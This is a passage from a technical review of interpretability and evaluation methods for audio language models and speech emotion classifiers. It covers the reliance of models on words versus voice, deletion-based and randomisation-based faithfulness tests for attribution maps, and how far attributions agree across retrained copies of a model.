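Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of questions whose correct answer is i. Suppose a model answers "neutral" 80% of the time and "angry" 20%, while 30% of the recordings are neutral and 10% are angry. It would get 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 26% right by chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% when given only the neutral transcripts, but this score is meaningless because the correct answer was always "neutral", which made its baseline 96.6% too. On the emotional recordings of the same sentences, it scored 34.9%, well above its baseline of 12.8%, so it got some information about emotion from the voice.

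Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on words than on the voice, but the low accuracies alone don't establish this. On wordless sounds, all the models scored lower than they would have by always guessing the most common label, so at least part of the problem is that they interpret voices badly. A model may also detect the emotion but fail to choose the right option. *Where Does the Sound Go?*, a 2026 study of such models, found relevant acoustic information in the last layer that the model failed to turn into the correct answer letter.

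The number of labels to choose from may matter too. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reran LISTEN with a neutral recording added for comparison, and Qwen2.5 scored 28.2%, compared with the 34.0% Chen and colleagues report without one. The paper suggests that having five to eight labels made the extra recording harder to use.

Changes within one model are better evidence. When Qwen2.5-Omni also received the neutral transcript, its accuracy on the same recordings fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, so the written words interfered with its judgement of the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose with the transcript, so this interference isn't common to all audio language models.

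### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in LISTEN, and several tests from 2026 measure the influence of words more directly. In *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the words suggest one emotion while a synthetic voice expresses another, and a judge model labels each answer "correct", "follows the text" or "other". These labels distinguish models that follow the words from models that make other errors.

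The best of the seven models named the emotion of the voice in only 14.6% of conflicting clips, and Gemini 3 Flash in 2.7%. Uniform guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy this far below chance suggests that the words pulled the answers away from the voice, although vague answers also count as wrong. When the conflict concerned the speaker's age or gender instead, Gemini 3 Flash was right 37.9% of the time and three other models more than 65%. How much a model relies on words therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

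Conflicting recordings are rare in practice, and a model might use the voice normally but follow the words when the two disagree. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, avoid this problem by measuring how much the original recording adds to its words. They calculate two gains in accuracy:

S = accuracy with the recording − accuracy with a synthetic reading of its transcript

H = accuracy with recording and transcript − accuracy with the transcript alone

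They tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks. All gains were close to zero on tasks that the words can answer, as one would expect. The other tasks concern either the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion, or patterns within it, such as which word the speaker stressed:

| Tasks and model | Accuracy | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 | 23.8 |
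| Whole recording, mean of open models | 46.7% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Patterns within it, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Patterns within it, mean of open models | 33.5% | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro thus got much more from the sound than the open models did. Peng and colleagues also found that a model's layers can contain information that its answers don't reflect. A probe on an early layer of Gemma-4 12B identified which of two segments had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, about chance. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on the task and given the segment boundaries. But extra training of some of the model's layers raised its accuracy on patterns within recordings from 35.4% to 66.2%, with almost no change on tasks about words.

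A model can also recognise a cue without acting on it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice agents on calls where the words stay the same but a change in the sound should change the agent's action. In one call, a caller agrees to have their electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor, but three still scheduled the disconnection and none placed the required hold on it.

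Mangla compares each agent with a pipeline that transcribes the call and passes only the text to a language model:

benefit of hearing = (agent's score on audio − its score on the transcript) − (the same difference for the pipeline)

Suppose an agent scores 0.50 on audio and 0.40 on the transcript, while the pipeline scores 0.34 and 0.36. The benefit is the agent's difference minus the pipeline's, or 0.10 − (−0.02) = 0.12. This subtraction removes the effect of transcription errors. Of the 23 agents that could also run on text, 11 had a benefit significantly above zero. For the four leading systems, Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the score by 0.04 and perfect decisions by 0.28.

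All these comparisons need the same model in every condition. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, estimated how much words and voice disagree in three collections of recordings. More disagreement made errors more likely whenever the model received audio. With transcripts alone, the direction of the effect on one collection depended on whether the model was gpt-audio-1.5 or the text model gpt-5.2. An analyst who used one model for audio and another for text could have mistaken this difference between models for an effect of the voice.

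### A recording and its transcript

Some systems receive a transcript along with the recording, so a separate question is whether they use the spoken or the written words. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) changed one detail in each transcript, such as "three cats" to "five cats", and told the models to answer from what they heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript in 16.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2%. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate automatic transcript, so that both sources were text, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. The models could therefore follow the instruction, but did so less reliably when the correct information was in the audio.

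A measured preference for text depends partly on the prompt. On English and Japanese recordings, Gemini followed the false transcript 19% of the time when the prompt gave the standard warning that the transcript might contain errors, 3.8% when the prompt called it deliberately corrupted, and 33% when Gemini first had to transcribe the audio itself.

*Listening or Reading?* examines a model that transcribes English speech and then translates it with both the recording and the transcript available. The researchers applied value zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues used to measure how much "les" contributes to "livres". On average, the speech accounted for only 2.3% of the contributions to the translation. When the researchers replaced part of the transcript with unrelated words, translation quality fell almost as fast as it did when the recording was unavailable.

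They then trained a version in which a quarter of the examples had such corrupted transcripts. The speech's share rose to only 5.1%, but translation quality hardly fell even when up to 30% of the transcript's words were wrong, so an input with a small share can still matter a great deal. When the transcript is correct, the recording mostly repeats it, and a low share doesn't show what the model will do when the two differ.

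The model still made little use of intonation. On pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis and need different translations, the new version scored 17.7 out of 100 with the recording and 15.4 without it.

### Shares of total relevance

Shapley values offer another way to calculate shares. *Dr. SHAP-AV* uses them to compare sound with lip movements in speech recognition:

audio share = Σ |φᵢₜ| over audio features / Σ |φᵢₜ| over all features

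Here φᵢₜ is the Shapley value of feature i for output token t, and both sums run over all tokens. In the two-by-two example, the same formula gives a share of 0.475 / 0.85 = 56% for the words and 44% for the voice.

Taking absolute values hides the direction of each effect and lets sampling errors add up. Five hundred irrelevant frames with an average error of 0.01 add up to the same total as ten features that each contribute 0.5. Such errors could account for part of the 38% to 46% share that audio kept in *Dr. SHAP-AV* even when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech.

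The audio share doesn't depend on whether the output is correct, so it can be high even when the audio misleads the model. The formula also can't separate words from voice in an ordinary frame map. Doing so requires a separate score for each, or recordings in which the two vary independently.

### Artefacts of synthetic and edited speech

Synthetic voices make it easy to vary words and voice independently, but they may not convey the intended emotion. A model that doesn't detect anger in an unconvincing angry voice may still use vocal cues. In Mangla's experiment, people chose the intended cue in 78% of judgements, compared with 26% by chance. But no person had rated 247 of the 309 clips used for scoring. A Gemini model had approved those, and it agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips where their ratings could be compared.

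Human actors can fail in the same way. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) left out the "fear" recordings of a widely used acted collection because they often sounded unnatural and didn't convey fear.

Models may also respond differently to speech because it is synthetic. Billa repeated the transcript experiment with synthetic versions of all 57,602 recordings. GPT-4o followed the false transcript 4.2 percentage points less often than with natural speech, while two open models followed it 2.2 and 3.5 points more often. Gemini's rate barely changed. Because the direction differs between models, no single correction would remove the effect for all of them.

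Peng and colleagues face the same problem with S, which compares natural with synthetic speech. H avoids it by using only the original recording, but supplying a transcript may change how a model treats the audio. A difference between models is therefore more convincing if it appears in both measures, though errors in the shared transcript could still affect both.

In a two-by-two test, the analyst can run all four recordings through the same synthesiser or editing software, so that traces of processing can't distinguish them. Listeners should check the emotion, and a speech recogniser can check that the words survived. For pitch edits like those of Pastor and colleagues, lowering the pitch by half a semitone and then raising it by the same amount is a useful control. If the probability of "happy" still drops sharply, the processing is responsible rather than the pitch.

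## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Attribution software returns a map for any model, even one with random weights, so an analyst needs tests that a bad map would fail. Deletion tests are a sensible first choice because they need only the map and some extra runs of the model. Randomisation checks need access to the weights, and tests with a known answer need specially prepared recordings and often a model trained on them.

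### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes the top-ranked audio in steps and records the model's confidence after each one. With a good ranking, confidence falls early and the area under the curve is small. Suppose a classifier labels a recording "angry" with a confidence of 0.90 (all numbers invented):

| Order of removal | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
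| Top-ranked first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

We calculate the area by averaging the confidence at the two ends of each step, adding up the averages and multiplying the sum by the step width. For the first row, this is 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.175 + 0.125) = 0.33.

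An area of 0.33 is little evidence of faithfulness by itself, because a fragile classifier loses confidence quickly whichever frames the analyst removes. The evidence is the gap of 0.20 between this area and the area from removing frames in random order. A single random order can give an unrepresentative area by chance, so the analyst should average over many orders and report how much their areas vary. Ranking the frames by loudness, as in the AudioMNIST study, is also a useful comparison.

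An insertion test starts from a fully masked recording and restores the top-ranked audio first. The last row, read from right to left, gives the insertion curve, with confidence at 0.55 when the top fifth is restored and 0.75 when the top two fifths are. *READ* (2026), a study of video models, points out that removing the lowest-ranked regions first keeps the same regions as restoring the top-ranked ones first, so reporting both adds nothing if the filling is the same. *READ* summarises each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area, which is 0.71 − 0.33 = 0.38 in this example. For random orders this difference averages zero, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

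A map can do well on deletion and badly on insertion. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) tested a sentiment model on 728 utterances. Deleting the top-ranked positions lowered the probability of the predicted class much faster than deleting random ones. The area under the curve of the probability drop, where higher is better, was 0.137 for top-ranked positions and 0.024 for random ones. But keeping only the top-ranked positions moved the predicted intensity further from its original value than keeping random ones did (0.180 compared with 0.166), and it raised the class probability on average. One likely reason is that the top-ranked positions all push the prediction in the same direction, so it becomes more extreme when the opposing evidence is removed.

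Both curves test only the order of the scores. Infidelity, one of the measures that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review, also tests their size. Applied to masked segments, it is

infidelity = average of (sum of the masked segments' scores − actual fall in the output)²

over many random masks. In the earlier example of "Get out", where either shout is enough for the label "angry", masking one shout changes nothing and masking both removes the label. No pair of scores fits all three cases, because 0 + 0 is not 1. Some infidelity can therefore remain even for the best possible scores, if the model combines cues in a way that adding up scores can't describe.

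### Why deletion can mislead in speech

When deleting part of a recording lowers a model's confidence, the model may have lost evidence, or it may have reacted to a recording unlike its training data, as in the "mains hum" experiments. The choice of what replaces the deleted part can also change which attribution method ranks highest. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison in which the ranking of six methods varied with the replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that the replacement also affected the order of the two best methods on breast MRI scans.

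Removing frames from speech also creates artificial edges. A sudden cut to zeros can produce a click, and a silence followed by a sudden onset resembles a plosive such as /t/. Removing ten neighbouring frames creates two edges, but removing ten scattered frames creates twenty, so a scattered ranking may do more damage per frame, whatever the frames contain. This can make a noisy map look more faithful than a smooth one, and it makes random orders a harder baseline to beat. The random control should remove runs of the same lengths as the map does, and fading the audio in and out over a few milliseconds reduces the clicks.

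In transcription, deleting a sound can also change later words, because those words can depend on the preceding text. Trinh and Mandel tested the map for each word by adding noise to its top-ranked regions and checking that the other words survived. Fucci and colleagues object that this treats the words as independent, so their own test uses the word error rate of whole sentences. They cap the rate at 100% because long invented passages would otherwise make it unstable. The cap also gives different rankings the same value on their curve once the transcript is completely wrong.

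*The Unheard Alternative* considers only the first 20% of deletion because the output means little after that. It also reports coverage, the share of outputs that still contain one of the two words being compared. With maps based on the difference score, removing just 2% of the spectrogram brought coverage below 20%. With the relative score, coverage was still above 30% after 20% was removed. The difference-score maps had highlighted audio that the model needed to produce the word at all, which a plain deletion test would have counted as a success. For ordinary transcripts, an analyst can avoid most of these problems by keeping the preceding text fixed and measuring each token's log-probability, which also tests each token's map separately.

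A masking method has an advantage if the test uses the same masking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method which zeroes features to score them should in theory be unbeatable on a deletion test based on probability, because the test repeats the method's own measurement. SPES and its deletion test, for example, both use zeros. Success on such a test mainly shows that the scores predict the effect of further zeroing. Ranjan and colleagues cautiously call their own insertion and deletion curves "proxy evidence".

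### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with several fillings. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results on images over black, average and blurred fillings. For speech, an analyst could use silence, average energy and background noise from the same recording. Mohamed, Hansen and Tan (2026) did something similar in *Finding Emotions Where They Belong* when they joined emotional recordings and filled the gaps with silence recorded in the same dataset rather than digital zeros. Using three fillings triples the computation. It's better to report each result separately, because an average can hide that two methods rank in a different order under different fillings. Averaging also doesn't help if all three fillings are unlike the model's training data.

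Training with masking, such as SpecAugment, exposes a model to inputs with gaps, but an analyst explaining a deployed model can't choose how its developers trained it. A copy retrained with masking is a different model, and it may rely on more cues than the original because masking sometimes hid each cue during training. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* instead blocks the model's attention to the removed regions, so that nothing has to replace them. In a speech Transformer, the remaining frames still contain some of the removed sound because the windows of neighbouring frames overlap.

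Removing parts of a recording can make it unlike the recordings the model was trained on, and retraining after removal addresses this problem most directly. In the version Sarpong and Commey describe, called ROAR (remove and retrain), the analyst removes the top-ranked share of each recording, trains a new model on the altered recordings, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. Testing three attribution methods and a random ranking at five levels of removal, with three training runs each, requires training 60 models.

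The result is also hard to interpret. Suppose the original classifier recognises anger only by loudness, and the map correctly marks the loud frames. Once these frames are removed, a fresh model can learn to use speaking rate instead and stay just as accurate, so the correct map fails the test. A fresh model can also infer the emotion from the gaps if the map marks short stretches in angry recordings and long ones in sad recordings. Because emotional cues are often redundant, an analyst probably learns more from ROAR about the dataset than about the classifier.

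### Randomising the weights or the labels

A map that ignores the model can still pass a deletion test. For example, ranking frames by loudness would often do well, because removing the loudest speech harms almost any speech model. To detect such maps, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the maps of trained image classifiers with those of deliberately impaired ones. In one check, they replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than guessing on new images. A map that reflects what the model learned should change in both cases.

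Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which scores regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps even when all the weights were random.

The signed scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the maps still looked much like the originals, and the absolute values of the scores stayed correlated. Adebayo and colleagues explain that these methods multiply the gradients by the input, so the input's structure remains visible in the maps even when the gradients are random.

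Multiplying gradients by the input waveform makes the scores depend on loudness. With equal gradients, a vowel sample of 0.5 gets a score 50 times as large as a background sample of 0.01. An analyst who plots absolute scores could therefore see high relevance on stressed vowels whether or not the emotion classifier has been trained.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map and a map from a random network may both highlight it. They therefore built tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so this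 time it passed.

Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a model has learned. But the choice of task doesn't fully explain the original result, because plain gradients did change on the same pictures. Yona and Greenfeld's other conclusion seems more important in practice. Both methods passed the checks on the new tasks, so the checks may be too weak to help an analyst choose between methods.

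Published checks of this kind on speech models appear to be rare. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) comes closest. It applies a version of LIME that masks whole instruments to ten untrained copies of a music classifier. The paper notes that a single explanation reveals little because LIME returns some weights for any model, so it compares which instruments ranked first across many songs.

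The check is easy to run on a speech classifier. The analyst randomises the final layer, then the Transformer layers from top to bottom, then the convolutional layers, and correlates the signed frame scores with the originals after each stage. If the correlation stays high, comparing the maps with the loudness contour may explain why. A recording of one command surrounded by silence is a weak test, as a single digit is, because any map will fall on the command. Recordings of two commands, with a model trained to report only the second, would make a better test.

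### Sounds with known positions

A map that changes with the weights can still highlight the wrong frames, so the next step is to compare it with a known answer. For speech sounds, the obvious reference is their marked boundaries, as in the TIMIT phoneme study. But a faithful map scores lower in this comparison whenever the recogniser uses evidence from a neighbouring sound, such as when it identifies the [n] in "fine" from the nasal end of the preceding vowel.

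Such scores also need a realistic upper limit. Dumpis and Virtanen measured the overlap between high-scoring windows and the marked household sounds, divided by the total time that either covered. Integrated gradients reached 0.39. Two networks built to locate sounds reached 0.42 and 0.45, so Dumpis and Virtanen conclude that integrated gradients come close. But the overlap depends on how high a window must score to count. With the best threshold for each network, the two networks reached 0.54 and 0.65, a much wider gap.

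*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks in which few parts of the audio could support the model's decision. One classifier detects the word "little" in audiobooks. The study explained 50 of its correct detections with LIME, random forests fitted to the effects of random masks, and a variant of KernelSHAP, each with two ways of filling the masked segments. The AUC, which is the chance that a segment inside the word ranked above one outside it, was close to 1.0 for every combination of method and filling.

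On a second task, counting kick drums, the KernelSHAP variant ranked best by deletion, measured as the fall in the model's score after masking the top segments, but worst by agreement with the known positions of the kicks. Each marked position included a nearly silent tail. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the highest AUC for agreement with the positions rose to almost 1.0 and the order of the methods stayed the same. I would trust the positions more here, because a model that counts kicks correctly 97% of the time must be using the kicks.

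For language models that take audio input, *TRACE* calculates the share of attribution that falls on the sound a question is about and the share that falls on other sounds. This detects a model that answers a question about a dog while relying on the sound of a slamming door. Each share needs to be compared with how long the sound lasts, because a map that spreads attribution evenly over time gives a long sound a large share.

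### Planted cues

Emotion has no obvious position in a recording, so Bolaños and colleagues added a cue at known positions. They inserted coughs at random points in all the "happy" recordings in IEMOCAP and trained a classifier on the result. Its AUC for detecting "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so it had clearly learned to use the coughs. The random-forest explanations ranked the segments with coughs above the others with an AUC of 0.92.

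They also computed an attribution map for one of these recordings using a classifier trained without coughs. That map peaked at the word "great" and gave the cough only a little relevance. Only the model changed, so loudness and the position of the speech can't explain the difference between the maps. A planted cue therefore provides a stronger randomisation check as well as a known answer.

The cue must still affect the classifier's output in each recording that the analyst scores. Even with a detection AUC of 0.943, the classifier may have also used the voice or ignored the cough in some recordings. Because the original recording without the cough exists, the analyst can measure the cough's effect exactly by running the model on both versions, with no artificial filling. The attribution's score for the cough should match this effect.

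A cough is short, distinct and often loud, so a method that finds one may still miss a tense voice. The planted cue should resemble the one the analyst suspects. To imitate a recording-room shortcut, an analyst could add a faint hum to every "sad" recording. To imitate a vocal cue, they could raise the pitch of a single word in one class and apply the same processing to the other classes without changing their pitch. Planting a particular word in one class and a pitch change in another would test whether a method separates textual from acoustic information.

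### Emotion recordings with marked boundaries

A few datasets mark where an emotion occurs in natural speech. *Speech Emotion Diarization* (Wang, Ravanelli and Yacoubi, 2023) introduces the Zaion Emotion Dataset, which contains 17 minutes of speech from online videos, divided into 180 utterances by 73 speakers. Five annotators marked the start and end of each happy, sad or angry stretch. Their agreement over 10-millisecond frames was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That may overstate how well people locate emotion in general, because Wang and colleagues kept only utterances with a single emotional stretch.

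Mohamed and colleagues built much longer recordings by joining two to four utterances with different emotions. The boundaries in these recordings mark where each utterance starts and ends, not where the emotion becomes audible, so an analyst can't use them to test scores for single frames. An analyst could use them for a coarser test, by asking a model about the second speaker's emotion and checking how much relevance is assigned to the first speaker's speech.

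Both kinds of boundary record what people hear, but a classifier's output may depend on a single sharp breath within a long angry stretch, or on how that stretch contrasts with the calm speech before it. High scores outside the boundaries are a reason to mask those frames and check whether the output changes, but they aren't errors in themselves.

### Acoustic cues in the top-ranked windows

In *Beyond Saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) instead compare the top-ranked audio with what research on vocal emotion would predict. They trained convolutional classifiers on two collections of acted English speech, CREMA-D (7,442 clips of 91 actors) and TESS (2,800 utterances by two actresses). The classifiers were 63% accurate on CREMA-D and 99% accurate on TESS.

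For each clip, they produced one map by masking patches of the spectrogram and another by concept relevance propagation. They selected the five 0.15-second windows with the most relevance and measured loudness, pitch and four other cues in them. Anger should come with high values of these cues and sadness with low ones. The researchers then subtracted the values for the whole clip or for random windows of the same length. These are some of the differences from the whole clip on CREMA-D, using concept relevance propagation:

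| Cue | Expected for anger | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness (sones) | higher | +0.43 | +0.03 |
| Pitch (semitones) | higher | −2.55 | −0.69 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio (dB) | higher | −3.00 | −0.12 |
| Variation in amplitude (dB) | higher | 0.00 | −0.045 |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the differences generally match expectations. For anger, loudness matches them, but pitch and the harmonics-to-noise ratio (how clear the voice is compared with its noise) differ in the opposite direction from what was expected. By the paper's criterion, this suggests that the map missed those cues.

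The pitch values are doubtful. For correctly classified sad clips, the top windows had an average pitch of 3.8 semitones above 27.5 Hz, or about 34 Hz, far below a normal speaking voice. The average presumably includes zeros for windows without a measurable pitch, such as those containing an [s]. If so, the drop of 2.55 semitones for anger may reflect more voiceless sound in the top windows rather than a lower voice.

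Even perfect results would mostly show that the attributions are plausible, because the comparison doesn't check whether the classifier used the windows. Picking the five loudest windows in every clip would give an even larger loudness difference for anger without running the classifier. The comparison with random windows has the same limitation, and Nasr and colleagues report it for only one cue, the variation in frequency (+0.01 for anger and −0.01 for sadness).

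They could fairly reply that a classifier that is right 63% of the time on six emotions, where guessing would give about 17%, must use some real emotional cues, and that loudness is a likely one. A map that marks loud windows in angry speech would then be somewhat more credible than one that doesn't, but this argument supports any map that follows loudness. They could also fairly point out that one of their two maps comes from masking, so its scores measure effects on the classifier, but this doesn't apply to the results in the table.

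Another possible reply is that the loudness pattern changes when the classifier is wrong. In misclassified clips, the top windows were about equally loud for anger (0.45) and sadness (0.43), whereas in correctly classified CREMA-D clips the values were 2.03 and 0.19. Nasr and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps reveal when the model misclassifies a clip. But quiet angry speech is both harder to classify and quieter in every window, so randomly chosen windows could show the same pattern.

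A direct test would be to mask the five top windows in each clip, then mask five random windows of the same length instead, and compare how far the probability of the predicted emotion falls. This would take only two extra runs of the classifier per clip. To test loudness specifically, the same windows could be turned down in volume rather than masked.

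## Whether repeated measurements agree

A deletion test checks one map against one model, so it doesn't show whether training the model again and repeating the attribution would produce the same map. Shen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning nine copies of the base-size wav2vec 2.0 that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They compared which parts of the same recordings ranked highest in each copy's map.

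### Nine copies of one model

The copies learned to identify speakers and their gender in 12,040 recordings of 40 people, and the action, object and location in spoken commands. Training left the convolutional layers unchanged, so all nine Transformers received identical vectors. Accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.9% on every task. Agreement between the copies' labels was at least 0.983, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

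The researchers applied plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and leave-one-out to the waveform, the spectrogram and the output of the convolutional layers, with silence as the reference input. They compared the raw scores, sums over 20-millisecond frames, and averages over words. For each pair of copies i and j, the agreement score is

agreement = average over recordings of |topᵢ ∩ topⱼ| / |topᵢ|

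where topᵢ is the set of positions with the highest 20% of copy i's scores. In a recording of 50 frames, each set contains 10. If both sets were random, each frame in the first would have a 10 in 50 chance of being in the second, so they would share 2 frames on average and score 0.2. Two random sets share four or more frames about 10% of the time, so a score of 0.4 on one recording means little. Averaging over a test set removes most of this luck.

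Without grouping, most combinations of method, input and task scored below 0.6. LIME was barely above chance in most cases. Integrated gradients usually did best. When applied to the convolutional output, it had a median of about 0.7 for gender, although results varied widely between pairs of copies. Summing the attribution scores by frame or averaging them by word did not generally improve the results.

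Agreement was acceptable only for commands, and only when Shen and colleagues masked whole words directly. Even then, it was lower for a command's location than for its action or object. For gender and speaker, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

### Reading the agreement score

Two copies of a model can agree completely about which word matters and still score below 0.6. Suppose "heat" covers 18 of 50 frames and both copies depend equally on those 18 frames and no others. Each copy's top ten is then an arbitrary choice from the 18, so the two sets share 10 × 10 / 18 ≈ 5.6 frames on average, for a score of 0.56. Averaging by word should fix this, because "heat" would rank first for both copies. But the word averages for commands didn't exceed 0.6 either, so the maps must also have differed in which words mattered.

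The score can also be high without any shared evidence. With silence as the reference, integrated gradients favours loud frames in every copy. If 20 of the 50 frames are loud and each copy's top ten is a random selection from them, two copies share 5 frames on average and score 0.5. Shen and colleagues' baseline of shuffled scores doesn't detect this effect, because shuffling also destroys the loudness pattern. This effect may explain part of the lead of integrated gradients. A stricter baseline would compare a trained copy's map with one from a copy whose Transformer has random weights.

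### Whether equal outputs imply equal evidence

Shen and colleagues assume that equally accurate copies of a model use comparable features, so they blame the attribution methods when the maps disagree. An earlier study of text classifiers made the same assumption. If it is wrong, the maps may differ because the copies use different features, and each map may be correct.

The agreement on labels is weak support for the assumption. Any two classifiers that are 99.9% accurate agree on nearly every recording, even if one identifies gender by pitch and the other by the resonances of the vocal tract. Shared errors would be more informative. Among recordings that at least one copy got wrong, agreement was 0.36 for gender and 0.68 for speaker. But each gender copy made only two or three errors in about 2,400 test recordings, too few to support a conclusion.

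In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. They trained groups of 100 networks on several datasets, including measurements of spoken letters, and compared maps only where two networks predicted the same class. They interpret low agreement as evidence that the networks use different features, but warn that attribution doesn't establish how the networks work internally. Disagreement between maps alone isn't enough to determine which of the two interpretations is correct.

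Varying the task while keeping the method fixed gives better evidence. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 text classifiers per task and explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which always gives the same scores for the same model. In one task, sentences in the first class contained "John" and sentences in the second contained "James". Each classifier's scores correlated almost perfectly with the average of the others. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two classifiers, because each classifier correlates more strongly with an average than with another classifier.

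The method was therefore reliable for a class with a marker word and much less reliable for a class without one. The same may be true of locations in spoken commands, because many commands name no room. The correct answer is then "none", and no word in the recording supports it.

### Separating the two explanations

An experiment with three steps could show how much of the disagreement comes from the method:

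1. Repeat the attribution on one fixed copy. For LIME, draw new masks. Gradients and leave-one-out give the same map every time, so shift the recording by a few milliseconds or add faint noise instead. Any disagreement comes from the method or from the copy's sensitivity to these tiny changes.
2. Compare maps from different copies. Disagreement beyond that in step 1 comes from retraining.
3. For two copies A and B, mask A's top-ranked frames in both, then B's, and measure how far the label's probability falls.

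Step 3 is necessary because retraining can change gradients without changing what the model depends on. These are invented results for two copies that really do use different evidence:

| | A's top frames masked | B's top frames masked | Random frames masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in copy A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Fall in copy B | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

If removing either set of frames lowered both probabilities by about 0.40, the copies would be relying on the same evidence, and each map would show only part of it. If removing either set lowered the probabilities no more than removing random frames, the maps would probably be noise, or the cues would be redundant.

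In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ran a version of the first two steps on networks that classify tumours from 30 measurements. They called a pair of measurements unstable if its order of importance reversed in more than 10% of comparisons. When they explained one network 20 times with KernelSHAP, using different background data, 11% of pairs were unstable. When they explained 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable. The second figure may be too high because the test data also changed between training runs. For another type of model, keeping the test data fixed reduced the share from 37% to 23%. Even so, retraining probably caused most of the instability.

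The balance may be different for LIME on speech. A three-second recording has 300 segments of 10 milliseconds, so LIME has to estimate 300 coefficients, and Shen and colleagues don't report how many masks they used. Much of LIME's disagreement could therefore be sampling error, which step 1 would reveal. LIME can give repeatable results elsewhere, as in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), where its maps correlated at about 0.85 across ten variants of the same image model.

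### Why neighbouring frames compete

Neighbouring windows in wav2vec 2.0 share 5 of their 25 milliseconds, and the sound in the middle of a vowel barely changes from one window to the next. A model can therefore get the same evidence from either frame. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of a cue in two neighbouring frames and both equal 1. Training may fix the sum of the weights at 1 but has little reason to prefer one split over another:

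| | Relevance of frame 21 | Relevance of frame 22 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Copy B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Both maps are correct, but they rank the frames in opposite orders. A Transformer can't assign weights to frame numbers this directly because it uses the same weights at every time step, but its attention can be higher on either frame.

In this example, adding the two scores restores perfect agreement. But averaging by word didn't help in the nine-seed experiment, which suggests that divided credit isn't the only problem. Shen and colleagues also blame noise in the scores of such short pieces of audio. Averaging may not remove this noise if neighbouring frames share the same errors.

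### The collinearity theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that disagreements like the one between copies A and B rule out an ideal ranking. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model's attribution gives the first a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. This differs from the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores.

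No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. The two frames above are enough to prove this. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. If it puts frame 21 first, stability requires the same order for copy B. But copy B gives frame 22 the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to copy B. If it puts frame 22 first, the same argument shows that it isn't faithful to copy A.

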